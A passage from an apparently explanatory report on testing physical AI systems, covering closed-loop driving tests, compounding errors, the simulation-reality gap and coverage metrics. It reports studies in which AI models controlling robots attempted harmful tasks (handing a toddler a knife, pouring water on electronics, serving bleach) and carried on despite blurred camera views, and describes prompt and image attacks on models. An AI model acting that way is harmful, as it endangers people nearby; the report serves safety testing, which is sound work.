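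Handing over to the driver takes longer. A driver who needs five seconds to take control would travel 75 metres at 54 kilometres an hour, more than twice the distance at which the car can detect an obstacle. The car has to start the handover before the fog gets thick, or slow down by itself while the driver gets ready. Stopping in the lane isn't safe if the drivers behind can't see the car.

A test of a system that can hand over control should count handovers separately from correct detections. If a car handles 900 of 1,000 foggy approaches correctly, hands over in time in 80 and misses the danger in 20, it is right in 98% of the approaches it attempts. That figure leaves out the 80 handovers, and a car that always handed over in fog would have no failures. The tester also needs to run the monitor in light mist and on clear days to measure how often it triggers a handover when the car could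 have continued.

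## Tests of systems that act on what they see

When a program steers a car, its output helps determine the next camera image, whereas a tester who runs a sign reader on stored images chooses the next one. If the program steers a little too far left, the next image shows the road from that position, and the next output may correct the error or add to it. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) describe this interaction as a closed loop in their survey *Physical AI*.

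Counting wrong outputs therefore doesn't show whether the car is safe. The tester has to find out whether the car can reach a bad state, a property ISO calls reachability.

### From single errors to a bad state

Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide drives in a lane 3.5 metres wide. It can drift 85 centimetres from the centre before it touches the line. At each step the controller removes a share k of the car's offset y, while an error e in reading the image pushes the car sideways:

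y(t+1) = (1 − k) · y(t) + e(t).

If the car starts in the centre and no error exceeds 5 centimetres, the offset cannot exceed 5/k centimetres, where k is the fraction of the offset that the controller removes at each step. A controller that removes 10% keeps the car within 50 centimetres of the centre, whatever order the errors come in. If it removes only 5%, the limit is 100 centimetres, and 37 consecutive 5-centimetre errors to the same side put the car over the line. The image-reading errors are equally large in both cars, so a test on single images would give both the same score.

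Formal tools can compute such limits for some small networks that control simple machines. When a large network steers a car using camera images, the size of the error depends on the image, and the image depends on the car's position. Testers then usually have to let the car drive and see where it ends up.

Testers also need to account for how small error probabilities compound over many steps. If each of 1,000 steps carries a 0.1% chance of a fatal error, and the errors are independent, the chance of failure is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%.

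But errors in neighbouring images are seldom independent, as in the tests of altered signs on commercial cars. If the errors come in clusters about 20 steps long, the trip has only about 50 separate chances to go wrong, and the chance of failure falls to about 5%. In the extreme case, where a fault lasts the whole trip and affects one trip in a thousand, the chance of failure is 0.1%.

But clustering makes failure more likely if the car can survive a single error. Suppose the car misses a stop sign only when three particular labels in a row are wrong, and each is wrong 1% of the time. It would miss the sign once in a million approaches if the errors were independent, but once in a hundred if the three labels always failed together.

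One error can also cause the next. A car that has drifted towards the verge encounters views that were rare in its training data, so its error rate may rise just when it needs to recover. In that case, a 0.1% error rate measured during good driving and the 63% are both underestimates.

### Compounding errors in imitation

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives a limit on how much worse than an expert a system can perform when it learns by copying that expert. Suppose a network is trained to choose the action that a human driver took for each image. Let ε be the probability that the network chooses a different action on the images that the human's driving produces, and let T be the number of steps. If each step costs at most 1, Ross and Bagnell proved that the network's expected total cost exceeds the driver's by at most εT².

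The square arises because the network's first mistake puts it in a situation the expert never got into, where in the worst case it makes a mistake at every remaining step. With ε at 0.1% and 100 steps, a network that always recovered at once would make 0.1 mistakes on average, and one that never recovered would make about 4.9. Over 200 steps the averages would be 0.2 and 18.8, so doubling the length of the drive doubles the first average and nearly quadruples the second.

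The formula gives an upper limit, and a car that steers back towards the centre of its lane accumulates far less error. Ross and Bagnell proposed training the network on situations that its own actions lead to, with the expert supplying the right action. If the expert can recover quickly from such situations, the extra error can grow roughly in proportion to T. Tests also need to include situations that the network's own actions lead to, because images recorded while a careful person drove contain few examples of a car that is already in trouble.

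### Recorded images and closed-loop tests

In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Haq, Shin and colleagues measured how much this matters by testing networks that steer a car from camera images both offline and online. In the offline test, each network predicted steering angles for a fixed sequence of images, and the researchers compared the predictions with the correct angles. In the online test, which was closed-loop, each network steered a simulated car, and the researchers measured how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane.

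The offline test missed many of the safety violations that occurred online, but whenever it showed large prediction errors, severe violations also occurred online. A follow-up, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), tried to save effort by using offline results to skip some of the online tests, but could not identify situations in which the offline test was reliable enough for that.

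An average error on recorded images can mislead. Suppose one network alternates quickly between turning the front wheels one degree too far left and one degree too far right, while another always turns them one degree too far left. Both have an average error of one degree. The first car wobbles slightly. If nothing corrects the second car, and its axles are 2.7 metres apart, it crosses the 85-centimetre margin after about 16 metres, or 1.2 seconds at 50 kilometres an hour.

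Recorded images are still a cheap way to find faults and rule out networks with large errors before track testing. However, low error on these images is weak evidence that the car will stay in its lane.

### Searching for the border of failure

A closed-loop test takes much longer than labelling an image, so testers need to avoid using most of their runs on easy roads. Search-based testing uses the result of each run to choose the next. The tester describes a scenario with a few numbers, such as the positions of points along a road, and scores each run by how close the car came to failing. A program then makes small changes to the scenarios where it came closest and runs them again.

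*Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) presents DeepJanus, a tool that looks for pairs of nearly identical inputs, one that the system handles and one that it doesn't. For a lane-keeping system in a simulator, such a pair might be two roads that differ only in one slightly tighter bend. Many pairs together trace the border between the roads the system handles and those it doesn't, and engineers can check on which side the roads they care about lie. The border for a well-trained system consisted almost entirely of unrealistic roads that break the rules of civil engineering, while the border for a poorly trained one included many roads that might be built.

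*DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues, 2021) instead spreads the search over a grid whose axes are features that people can interpret, such as how sharply a road bends. Each cell keeps the road that brought the system closest to failure. A developer can then see, for example, that failures occur on roads with sharp bends, which is easier to act on than a list of unrelated crashes.

In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (October 2026) added explanations of the network to the search. They tested a small rover that a neural network steers round a taped track. The search places up to ten circles of noise, each with a radius of 3 to 10 pixels, on the camera image to change the steering as much as possible while altering few pixels. Because the circles stay in the same place in every frame,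 they resemble dirt on a lens more than an object beside the track.

To guide where the search places the circles, Sohail and colleagues picked 51 varied images from a set of 16,048 and used integrated gradients, a technique that estimates each pixel's contribution to an output by following the gradient from a black image to the real one. They summed the contributions over the 51 images to map the regions that influence the steering most. The search then adds, moves, resizes or removes a circle at random, favouring those regions, and measures the average change in steering over all 51 images. It discards a pattern if another is at least as good on both effect and size and better on one of them.

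The team then ran the surviving patterns in a simulator to see whether the rover left the track. A median of 70.0% of patterns made it do so when explanations guided the search, against 53.85% for an unguided search. The explanations account for only part of that difference, because the unguided search also lacked the running archive of good patterns. A version with the archive but without the explanations reached 57.5%, so the explanations added 12.5 percentage points. Designing each pattern for only one image gave 50.0%.

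The search had used recorded images to select patterns for their effect on the steering or for their small size, but in the closed loop the rover stayed on the track with some of them. The team then tested 60 of the 600 guided patterns on a real rover, once each. About a third of the real failures came from patterns that hadn't caused a failure in simulation. None of these percentages estimates how often a rover would fail in ordinary use, because the search was designed to find failures.

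### General models and physical tasks

Large models that take pictures and text can now control robots and vehicles, either directly or after further training. Some tests of these models involve no control. *REDPHYS* (Lou, Zheng and Zhao, 2026) applied 12 test methods to 13 models, using 832 cases from seven physical domains, including driving, grasping and manipulation. In each case, the model answers a question about a picture, for example what a vehicle will do next. Some methods alter the pixels, some place a patch in the scene, and others add misleading instructions. The attacker prepares each case on other models and gets one try.

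Without an attack, the models answered 67.1% of the questions correctly on average. Misleading instructions added to the prompt had an average "attack success rate" of 64.8%. The most successful image attack, which adjusted the picture and a caption together, reached 54.6%, and the patch reached 33.0%.

The last figure probably means that the patch did almost nothing. The models got 32.9% of the unaltered cases wrong, and for 12 of the 13 models the patch's success rate was within one percentage point of the ordinary error rate, so the success rates seem to include questions that a model would have got wrong anyway. Subtracting the ordinary errors leaves about 32 points for the misleading instructions and 22 for the best image attack. Blending in a second picture, without any search, added 12 points. Lou and colleagues also found that neither larger models nor models trained further on physical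 reasoning were reliably more robust.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested models that output movements. It builds on LIBERO, a collection of tasks for a simulated robot arm, and varies seven things: object layout, camera viewpoint, the arm's starting position, instruction wording, lighting, background and sensor noise. Modest changes in the viewpoint or starting position cut the success rate from 95% to below 30%. Compounding errors may explain part of this drop, because an arm that starts somewhere unfamiliar has to act on unfamiliar images from the first step.

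Changing the wording of the instructions had little effect because, as further experiments showed, the models tended to ignore the instructions altogether. They had apparently learned which movement goes with which scene. This would count as a good result on a stability test that only rewords instructions, so a tester also has to include instructions that ask for something different and check that the movement changes.

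### Paired routes in a driving simulator

A changed route may be harder than the routes a driving model has encountered before just because of the traffic or the shape of the road. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, control for this by pairing each changed route with an unchanged one at the same place, with the same traffic. Their benchmark has 100 such pairs and 17 kinds of change, all in the CARLA driving simulator. They ran seven learned driving models three times each.

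The success rate fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms, and the average rate dropped from 63% to 48%. The four strongest learned models and a rule-based driver scored as follows.

| Driving system | Success on unchanged routes | Success on changed routes |
|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| Rule-based driver | 97.0% | 95.3% |

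PlanT 2.0 and the rule-based driver receive the true positions of objects from the simulator, so misread camera images can't explain why PlanT 2.0 lost 27 points. Because Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended the rule-based driver to handle the new situations, its score shows that the routes can be driven, but not that written rules cope better with unexpected situations.

Some of the changes test closed-loop stability in the strict sense, because the car should drive on as before. For example, a traffic cone stands in the next lane, or pedestrians stand safely on the pavement. Other changes require unfamiliar behaviour, such as stopping and waiting at a completely blocked road. The four strongest models did worst on these, and their combined score for driving quality and success fell by an average of 53.6%.

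In one such run, TransFuser++ correctly detected the vehicle blocking the road but still planned to drive on at full speed. A test that checked only its object labels would have counted this as a pass. The most extreme change was a wall across the road, usually printed with a life-sized picture of a road. All four models went from near-perfect scores to zero, including TransFuser++, which has a lidar that could measure the distance to the wall.

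The routes average only 219 metres. That makes it easier to trace a failure to one cause, but leaves little time for small errors to build up.

### From text to a robot's actions

Developers often test a general model's judgment by describing a situation in words. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) compared such tests with closed-loop tests for five of Anthropic's Claude models. The models nearly always behaved well in six everyday scenarios presented as text, but when they controlled a simulated robot in the same scenarios, they often misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so 30% isn't an estimate of how often this would happen in ordinary homes.

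A robot can also create the danger itself, and a fixed set of test images easily leaves this out. *SayDo* (2026), a set of eleven tasks for comparing chat with robot control, includes several such cases. In one, the robot has just knocked over a laboratory culture and must return a tube standing in the spill to its rack. In another, it is holding a flammable aerosol over a hob it has just switched on when someone tells it to put the can down in front of itself.

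Tests on real robot arms have found similar failures. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control of a robot arm with two cameras in five tasks, and the model produced the harmful outcome in all five. One task was to carry a cup of water along a path that crossed a bare computer memory module. The arm's wrist camera clearly showed the module, but the model gave no warning and poured water over it.

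### Robocurve's tests on real arms

The research group Robocurve ran many more trials in its RoboHarm test of September 2026, which put three models in control of a pair of real robot arms and asked them to carry out five dangerous tasks. The newsletter Popular AI reported 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials (*AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*, 2026).

In November Robocurve followed this with RoboSpoof, which also varied what the models could see. *Одно мутное пятно на камере* ("One cloudy spot on the camera"), an article on the Russian news site SecurityLab (2026), reports that five models each controlled a real robot with two arms and three cameras. The five tasks included stabbing an object that turned out to be a baby doll, pouring water into a toaster and making someone a drink from a bottle marked as bleach. The right response was always to refuse. The bottles and cups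 were empty, and the electrical socket used in another task was not live.

Robocurve ran 300 trials with clear images, 300 with blurred ones, and 300 in which software replaced the dangerous objects with harmless ones, for example by showing an apple in place of the doll. The models attempted the dangerous task in 81 (27%), 263 (88%) and 291 (97%) of these trials, respectively. Robocurve used a real machine but applied the perturbations digitally, altering the images after the cameras had captured them and leaving the physical objects in place.

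The 97% and the 88% reflect different faults. A model shown a knife and an apple has no reason to refuse to cut, so the 97% is mainly the fault of a system that can't tell whether its images are genuine. A blurred image, however, plainly shows that the camera's view is poor. The models could have stopped or asked for a clearer view, but they usually carried on. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most cautious, attempting 45% of the tasks with blurred images, while the other four models attempted 97 to 100%.

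These figures count attempts judged by a separate AI model. Nobody checked where the objects ended up, so an attempt may have missed its target. To compare the blur with a greasy lens, a tester would also have to measure how much detail each removes.

The 27% with clear images doesn't show that models had become more careful since September, when they explicitly refused only 7% of the time. Robocurve used a different set of models in each test, and the 27% counts attempts, while the 7% counts explicit refusals. A robot that fumbles and gives up hasn't refused, but it may not have made an attempt either.

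### How few trials there are

Gao and colleagues point out that real trials take time, equipment and often a person to supervise and reset the scene. A failure can also break something. In Sohail and colleagues' rover tests, someone had to set up each run, watch the battery and put the robot back. After every recharge, the rover had to complete two normal laps before testing resumed. They understandably ran each pattern only once, but one run can't distinguish a pattern that always fails from one that fails occasionally.

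The five tasks on GPT-6 Astra's arm also had one trial each. A task that goes wrong one time in 20 could still have gone wrong in its single trial. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* therefore presents the results as evidence that the danger is real and doesn't estimate a failure rate.

RoboSpoof's 900 trials covered five models, five tasks and three kinds of image, which leaves only 12 trials for each combination if Robocurve split them evenly. A model that attempts a task 78% of the time would have about a 1 in 20 chance of attempting it in all 12. Gemini 4 Argon's 45% with blurred images comes from 60 trials, and its 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from 33 to 58%.

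Comparing two robots takes even more trials. If one succeeds in nine of ten attempts and the other in six of ten, a gap at least that large would appear about three times in ten even if the robots were equally good. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 90% and 80%, a tester needs about 200 trials of each robot. At five minutes a trial, including the reset, the 400 trials take about 33 hours.

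These calculations assume that trials are independent, but trials of the same task tend to have similar outcomes. In RoboHarm, 20 of the 22 refusals came from one model refusing one task. If the 300 trials were split evenly across three models and five tasks, each combination had 20 trials, so that model refused that task every time. The other 280 trials produced two refusals. If Robocurve had left out that task, the refusal rate would have been at most 2 in 240, or 0.8%, instead of 7.3%.

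Repeating the same five tasks more times would hardly reduce the uncertainty about how often models refuse dangerous requests in general. A tester who can run 300 trials would learn more about this by running 60 different tasks five times each.

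## Simulation and its gap from reality

A simulator can run thousands of trials overnight without anyone resetting the scene or paying for a crash. Fremont and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated 1,294 encounters between a car and a pedestrian. On a test track, about eight people needed half a day to set up the same encounter and another half day to complete around 25 runs.

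Simulated runs of a car are useful only if the real car would have behaved in much the same way. The reality gap is the difference between what happens in a simulated test and what happens in the corresponding real one.

### From pure software to the open road

Testers can swap the simulated parts of a test for real ones a few at a time. In a model-in-the-loop test, the driving logic and everything around it are mathematical models, so an engineer can try a braking rule before anyone has written the car's software. A software-in-the-loop test runs the actual driving software in a simulated world. A hardware-in-the-loop test adds the car's own control computer, which receives simulated signals, and can reveal that the computer is too slow.

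In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a real vehicle drives on an empty area or on rollers while its software receives simulated sensor data. The simulator tracks the vehicle's movement and updates the data to match. Mixed reality keeps the real sensors and adds virtual objects to their output, such as a simulated pedestrian in a live camera image. Scaled vehicles are model cars with real sensors and motors, and are cheap enough to crash. Full-size cars are tested on closed tracks with dummies and hired drivers, or on public roads among ordinary road users.

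The table shows a typical set-up at each step. "Scenario" here means only the road and its surroundings.

| Step | Scenario | Actors | Perception | Localization | Actuation | Control computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated |
| Software in the loop | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated |
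| Hardware in the loop | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Real |
| Vehicle in the loop | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Real | Real | Real |
| Mixed reality | Real | Mixed | Mixed | Real | Real | Real |
| Scaled vehicle | Real, small | Real, small | Real | Varies | Real, small | Varies |
| Closed track | Real | Dummies, hired drivers | Real | Real | Real | Real |
| Public road | Real | Real | Real | Real | Real | Real |

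The six parts come from Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), who warn in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that the names of the steps don't show which parts are real. In one experiment with a model car, the driving software ran on a workstation even in the test labelled "real-world", and motion-capture cameras in the room gave one of the driving systems the car's position. A part can also be real when nothing is moving, for example when a tester uses camera images from an old drive. A test report should therefore state the condition of each part.

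### False confidence and false alarms

If a simulator is easier than reality, it misses failures that the real car would have, which gives its users false confidence. A simulator can also produce false alarms, which are failures that don't happen in reality, and engineers may then look for a fault in the car when the fault is in the simulator.

Suppose a tester runs 100 scenarios both in simulation and on a real car.

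| | Fails in reality | Passes in reality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Passes in simulation | 6 | 74 | 80 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

Of the 20 simulated failures, 9 (45%) are real and 11 are false alarms. The simulator found 9 of the 15 real failures (60%) and missed 6. These two percentages are more informative than overall agreement. Simulation and reality agree on 9 + 74 = 83 of the 100 scenarios, but a simulator that passed every scenario would agree with reality on 85 while detecting no failures.

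Fremont and colleagues' track tests show how hard it is to obtain the second percentage. In their scenario, a car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. They built a simulated copy of the track from laser scans and photographs, and varied when the pedestrian set off, how far he walked before hesitating, and how long he hesitated. They counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres, which happened in 2% of the simulated runs.

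They then chose seven of these cases to run on a track with a full-size car and a dummy on a motorised platform. Two had been unsafe in simulation, three marginal and two clearly safe. The unsafe cases were unsafe again in 5 of their 8 track runs, including one collision. The other cases stayed safe in 14 of 15 runs. The exception was a marginal case in which the car had kept 5.85 metres away in simulation but came within 1.94 metres in one of its three track runs.

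So most of the simulated failures were real, but these results don't show what share of the real failures the simulator had found. Only about 26 cases failed in simulation, and about 1,268 passed. If five in eight of the simulated failures are real, that makes about 16 real failures. If 2% of the cases that passed would fail on the track, the simulator missed about 25 more, which is most of the total. The team ran the clearly safe cases only five times, far too few to rule out a rate of 2%. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, worked through an example of reasoning formally about how well synthetic and real outcomes agree, but they call it a first step.

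A single simulated run of a test isn't conclusive. Fremont and colleagues fed the pedestrian timings measured on the track back into the simulator and ran each test five times. The five simulated drives differed even though the simulator was deterministic, so the variation came from the driving software or its connection to the simulator. They differed much more from the real drive than from one another. For instance, the simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator didn't properly model a slight uphill slope.

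### Four kinds of test on one small car

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) compared four of the steps, which let them trace wrong results to particular parts of the simulation. They used a model car with a camera and a depth sensor with a range of 5 metres, and built a simulated copy of the car and its indoor tracks.

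The team tested two driving systems separately. The end-to-end system is a single neural network that turns camera images into driving commands. The team trained it on data from 50 laps that the real car drove in one room. The modular system groups the depth sensor's points into obstacles, plans a path around them and steers along it.

Each system drove three courses. The easy course had two obstacles on straight stretches, in plain view. The hard one had an obstacle on a bend and another just after it. The third was in a different room, with a cluttered background and a track the network had not been trained on. In the vehicle-in-the-loop test, the real car drove but the system received only simulated sensor data. In mixed reality, it received real sensor data with simulated obstacles added. The table gives the share of runs in which the car hit something or left its lane.

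| System and course | Software in the loop | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| End-to-end, other room | 0/3 | Not run | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Modular, easy | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Modular, hard | 0/8 | 2/8 | 4/8 | 4/8 |
| Modular, other room | 0/3 | Not run | 0/3 | 0/3 |

The pure software test agreed with the real-world test only where neither car failed. The real car failed in seven runs and the simulated car in five, but they never failed with the same system on the same course, so both percentages from the worked example would be zero.

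The end-to-end system's failures on the hard course were false alarms. Its network was trained on real images, and the simulated ones looked quite different. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, simulated images with obstacles scored 0.21 against the real ones. Using the real car didn't help while the images were still simulated. With real images and simulated obstacles, which scored 0.93, all five runs succeeded.

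In the other room, the same system produced false confidence, probably because the unfamiliar real surroundings caused network errors that the simulator's plainer scenery did not.

The modular system failed on the hard course for a different reason. The real depth sensor picked up the obstacles late, whereas the simulated sensor was close to ideal. To check this, the team bypassed the sensor and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The real car then completed all eight runs, and the distance between its path and the simulated one fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25.

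The simulated car also moved differently. Given the same steering commands, the real car turned left with a radius of 1.79 metres, and the simulated car's radius was 0.81 metres smaller. On right turns the error was only 0.16 metres, so the team had probably calibrated the simulated car on right turns. The vehicle-in-the-loop test removed nearly all of this error, as expected, because it uses a real car. But the end-to-end system still raised false alarms, and the modular system's two failures occurred at different places from those in the real-world test. Sensing was therefore a bigger problem than motion in this experiment.

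Some of the agreement in the table may be luck. Two tests that each fail half the time will produce the same number of failures in eight runs about one time in five, so the match between mixed reality and reality on the hard course is weak evidence by itself. The collisions also happened at the same obstacle, which is stronger evidence. The tracks were simple and the simulator wasn't fully photorealistic, which may have widened the gap. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco expect similar problems with full-size cars and industrial simulators, though of a different magnitude.

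They suggest using software tests for broad coverage and then replaying critical or failing cases with a real vehicle. If testers replay only the simulated failures, however, they will find false alarms but miss failures that occur only with the real vehicle. All seven real failures here occurred on courses that the same system had passed in software, so testers also have to replay some of the simulated passes.

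### What researchers measure and what companies do

The October 2026 mapping study by Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues covers 235 peer-reviewed studies of the reality gap in driving, selected from 4,195 publications. Of the selected studies, 179 (76%) try to reduce the gap, and the other 56 only measure it.

Nearly all the studies report some kind of check, but most of the checks are narrow. The mapping distinguishes four families of metrics:

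- how closely simulated sensor data match real data
- how the driving system behaves
- how the vehicle moves
- safety outcomes, such as collisions

Only 61 studies report metrics from more than one of the four families, and only three report metrics from all four. Sensor comparisons appear in 107 studies and safety outcomes in 34. So a study may show that simulated laser points have become more realistic without showing whether a car that relies on them brakes in time.

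The 61 studies aren't necessarily better than the others. A study of one sensor may need only one kind of metric, and a study that reports all four may not establish that an error in the images changed the car's behaviour or the test result. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues want researchers to use paired simulated and real runs to trace errors from the images through the car's behaviour to the test result, and to publish the full pass/fail table. Eighty percent of the studies release no code, data or other material, which makes them hard to recheck. The mapping also leaves out industrial reports, so companies may know more than it shows.

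For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies in Sweden, China, Germany, Britain, Japan and Belgium, which gives a partial view of what companies do. Eight of them described in-the-loop testing. They don't always follow its steps in order, and may return to simulation after the software changes.

The interviewees judged a simulator by what they needed to test. A simple one may be good enough for testing a planner but useless for testing perception, because light, shadows and reflections are hard to reproduce. One interviewee said that converting a network to run on the car's computer can change its outputs, a gap that better graphics can't close, so engineers repeat the simulation tests after the conversion.

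The interviewees knew of no reliable way to decide when generated scenarios are realistic enough, and had no general remedy for occasional failures that don't recur under the same conditions. Song and colleagues found seven of the nine interviewees through existing contacts and relied on their accounts without inspecting any tests. The interviews show how these engineers choose their tests, but not how often those tests produce wrong results.

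### Calibrated sensors, rebuilt scenes and generated worlds

One remedy is to make the simulated sensor as imperfect as the real one. Suppose 20 simulated laser beams hit a pedestrian in a dark coat and all 20 return a point. If the real lidar loses 60% of those points because the coat reflects poorly, only 8 remain. A detector that needs at least 10 points would find the pedestrian in simulation but miss them in reality. Engineers therefore measure the real lidar's losses for different materials and distances, then remove the same share of simulated points. The mapping includes 28 studies that model sensors in this or a similar way, half of them for lidar.

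Calibration works only for the conditions measured, as the model car's left turns showed. It can also miss the pattern of errors even when it matches the average. If the real sensor loses every point on the coat but none on the face and hands, deleting points at random won't reproduce that pattern.

A second remedy is to rebuild a real scene from recordings. In a common method, software fills a virtual space with millions of small coloured blobs and adjusts them until they reproduce the recorded camera images. It can then render the view from a slightly different position, so a driving system can steer and see the result. Developers can check the rendering by holding back some recorded images and comparing them with the rendered ones. That check covers only positions near the recorded route. If the car swerves two metres to the side, the software may have to show surfaces that no camera recorded.

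The other road users are harder to rebuild. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the driving program openpilot, reports tests in three simulators of this kind. In one, AlpaSim, the other road users repeated their recorded movements. *DriveE2E* (2025) uses the same approach and acknowledges that the recorded road users don't react to the tested car. If the tested car brakes where the original drove on, the car behind may run into it, and the collision is a false alarm. If a recorded driver made room for the original car to merge, he will do the same when the tested car merges much more aggressively, which gives false confidence. Programmed traffic can react, but its behaviour may be unstable or unrealistic, as *DriveE2E* notes.

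Some tests built from recordings have almost no feedback loop. In the first version of NAVSIM, a driving benchmark, the system plans once from recorded images and does not observe the result of its plan. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore classifies it as an open-loop test.

The third remedy replaces the fixed scene with a world model, a neural network that takes the current images and an action, such as turning left, and generates the images that should come next. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes one that generates the views from seven cameras for up to 45 seconds, and Xiaomi's driving software can drive in the generated scene. The model can add events that recordings seldom contain, such as a horse in a city street or rocks rolling onto a mountain road.

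Much of the evidence on generated worlds comes from tests with robot arms. Researchers run several control programs, known as policies, in the generated world and elsewhere, then calculate how closely the two sets of success rates correlate. A correlation of 1 means the paired rates lie on a rising straight line.

- *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 with a leaderboard of real-world robot tests, across eight policies. The whole comparison took 100 hours of computing on one type of high-end graphics chip.
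- *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also reports strong correlations with real trials, on four tasks. The scores were slightly higher in the generated world than in reality, and the starting positions came from the same range as the training data.
- *BWM* (2026) compares six generated worlds using five policies. Their correlations run from 0.483 to 0.986, but the reference is a conventional simulator, so they don't show agreement with reality.

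These are strong results, particularly the first, but a high correlation does not establish that scores in the generated world match those in reality. If every policy scored 20 points higher in the generated world, the correlation would still be 1. The developers could pick the best policy but would badly misjudge whether it was good enough to use.

Even the choice of policy can go wrong. *PrimeSim* (2026) tests eight robot policies in two generated worlds and uses a conventional simulator as the reference. One world put all eight in the right order. The other had a correlation of 0.91, but it underrated the three strongest policies:

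| Success in the reference simulator | Success in the generated world |
|---|---|
| 79.0% | 67.0% |
| 82.0% | 69.3% |
| 85.0% | 66.7% |

The best policy ranked last among the three. The overall correlation stayed high because the eight policies ranged from 29% to 85%, and a very bad policy is easy to tell from a good one. Developers usually have to choose between versions that perform similarly.

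*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that a simulated world can rank familiar policies correctly and still misrank a new one that gets into unfamiliar situations or exploits an error in the generated images. Ranking a new policy therefore requires new real-world trials, especially if it works differently from the old ones.

### Realistic pictures and trustworthy verdicts

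More realistic images can improve a test. On the model car, real camera images removed the false alarms that the simulated ones had caused. But greater visual realism doesn't always help, as Mohamed and Huang found with fog, and some errors don't show up in images. If a real car's brakes respond a tenth of a second later than the simulated ones, the car travels another 1.4 metres at 50 kilometres an hour, which is enough to turn a near miss into a collision.

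A high score for image quality doesn't guarantee that a generated world will respond correctly to steering. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) compared two generated driving worlds, Vista and Epona, and found that the one with the better pictures was worse at following the car's actions. Two models are too few to show that this is common.

Oefinger and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. Models that generate worlds, like networks that learn to drive by copying people, are trained on few examples of a car in trouble, so the worlds they generate are likely to be least reliable when the driving system is about to fail. Rebuilt scenes have less of this problem, because developers can at least compare them with the original recording.

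The same paper proposes five levels of evidence for a generated world, each of which requires the ones before it:

1. The images look coherent. This says nothing about the driving system.
2. Different actions lead to suitably different results.
3. The developers state the conditions and the length of drive for which the world's reactions match reality, and the program refuses to give a verdict outside them.
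4. Testers can tell whether a failure came from the generated world or from the driving system.
5. Within the stated conditions, measured outcomes agree with those of real tests.

By this standard, the robot-arm correlations are evidence for the last level, but they are weak evidence until the developers also state the conditions under which the agreement no longer holds. The scheme is still a proposal. No general method exists for recognising inputs outside a generated world's limits, and data on real failures, which the fourth level needs, are scarce.

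Concern about the gap between simulation and reality predates generated worlds. In *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, Alderson and Doyle (2010) warned that simulation and rapid prototyping had made it "relatively easy to demonstrate almost anything" under sufficiently ideal conditions. They argued that making a system work under those conditions usually takes only a small fraction of the complexity needed to keep it working when its parts and surroundings vary. A successful demonstration may therefore leave most of the engineering untested.

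Their argument concerns complex networks in general and doesn't measure how often demonstrations mislead, but it suggests a practical check. A tester can list what a simulation idealises, such as exact obstacle positions, instant braking or traffic that always makes room, and replace each item with values measured on a real car. If the system passes with instant braking but fails with a realistic delay, the original pass depended on the idealised brakes.

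## What test coverage measures

Test coverage is the share of a defined set of conditions, scenarios or program parts that the tests have exercised. Engineers use it to judge whether they have tested enough, since even a perfect simulator runs only the situations a tester gives it. Test drives that include 40 of a country's 50 kinds of road sign cover 80% of them. The same drives may cover every type of road but almost none of the possible combinations of weather and traffic, so a coverage figure means little without the list of items it counts.

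### Program parts

In ordinary software, test coverage often measures the share of a program's lines that the tests run, since tests can't reveal an error in a line they never run. This measure is of little use for a neural network, because nearly every input runs the same lines and the result depends on the learned weights. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that, for most of the networks they tested, a single random input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons, the small calculating units that make up a network.

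They therefore proposed neuron coverage. For a set of tests and a threshold t,

neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds t in at least one test) / (all neurons).

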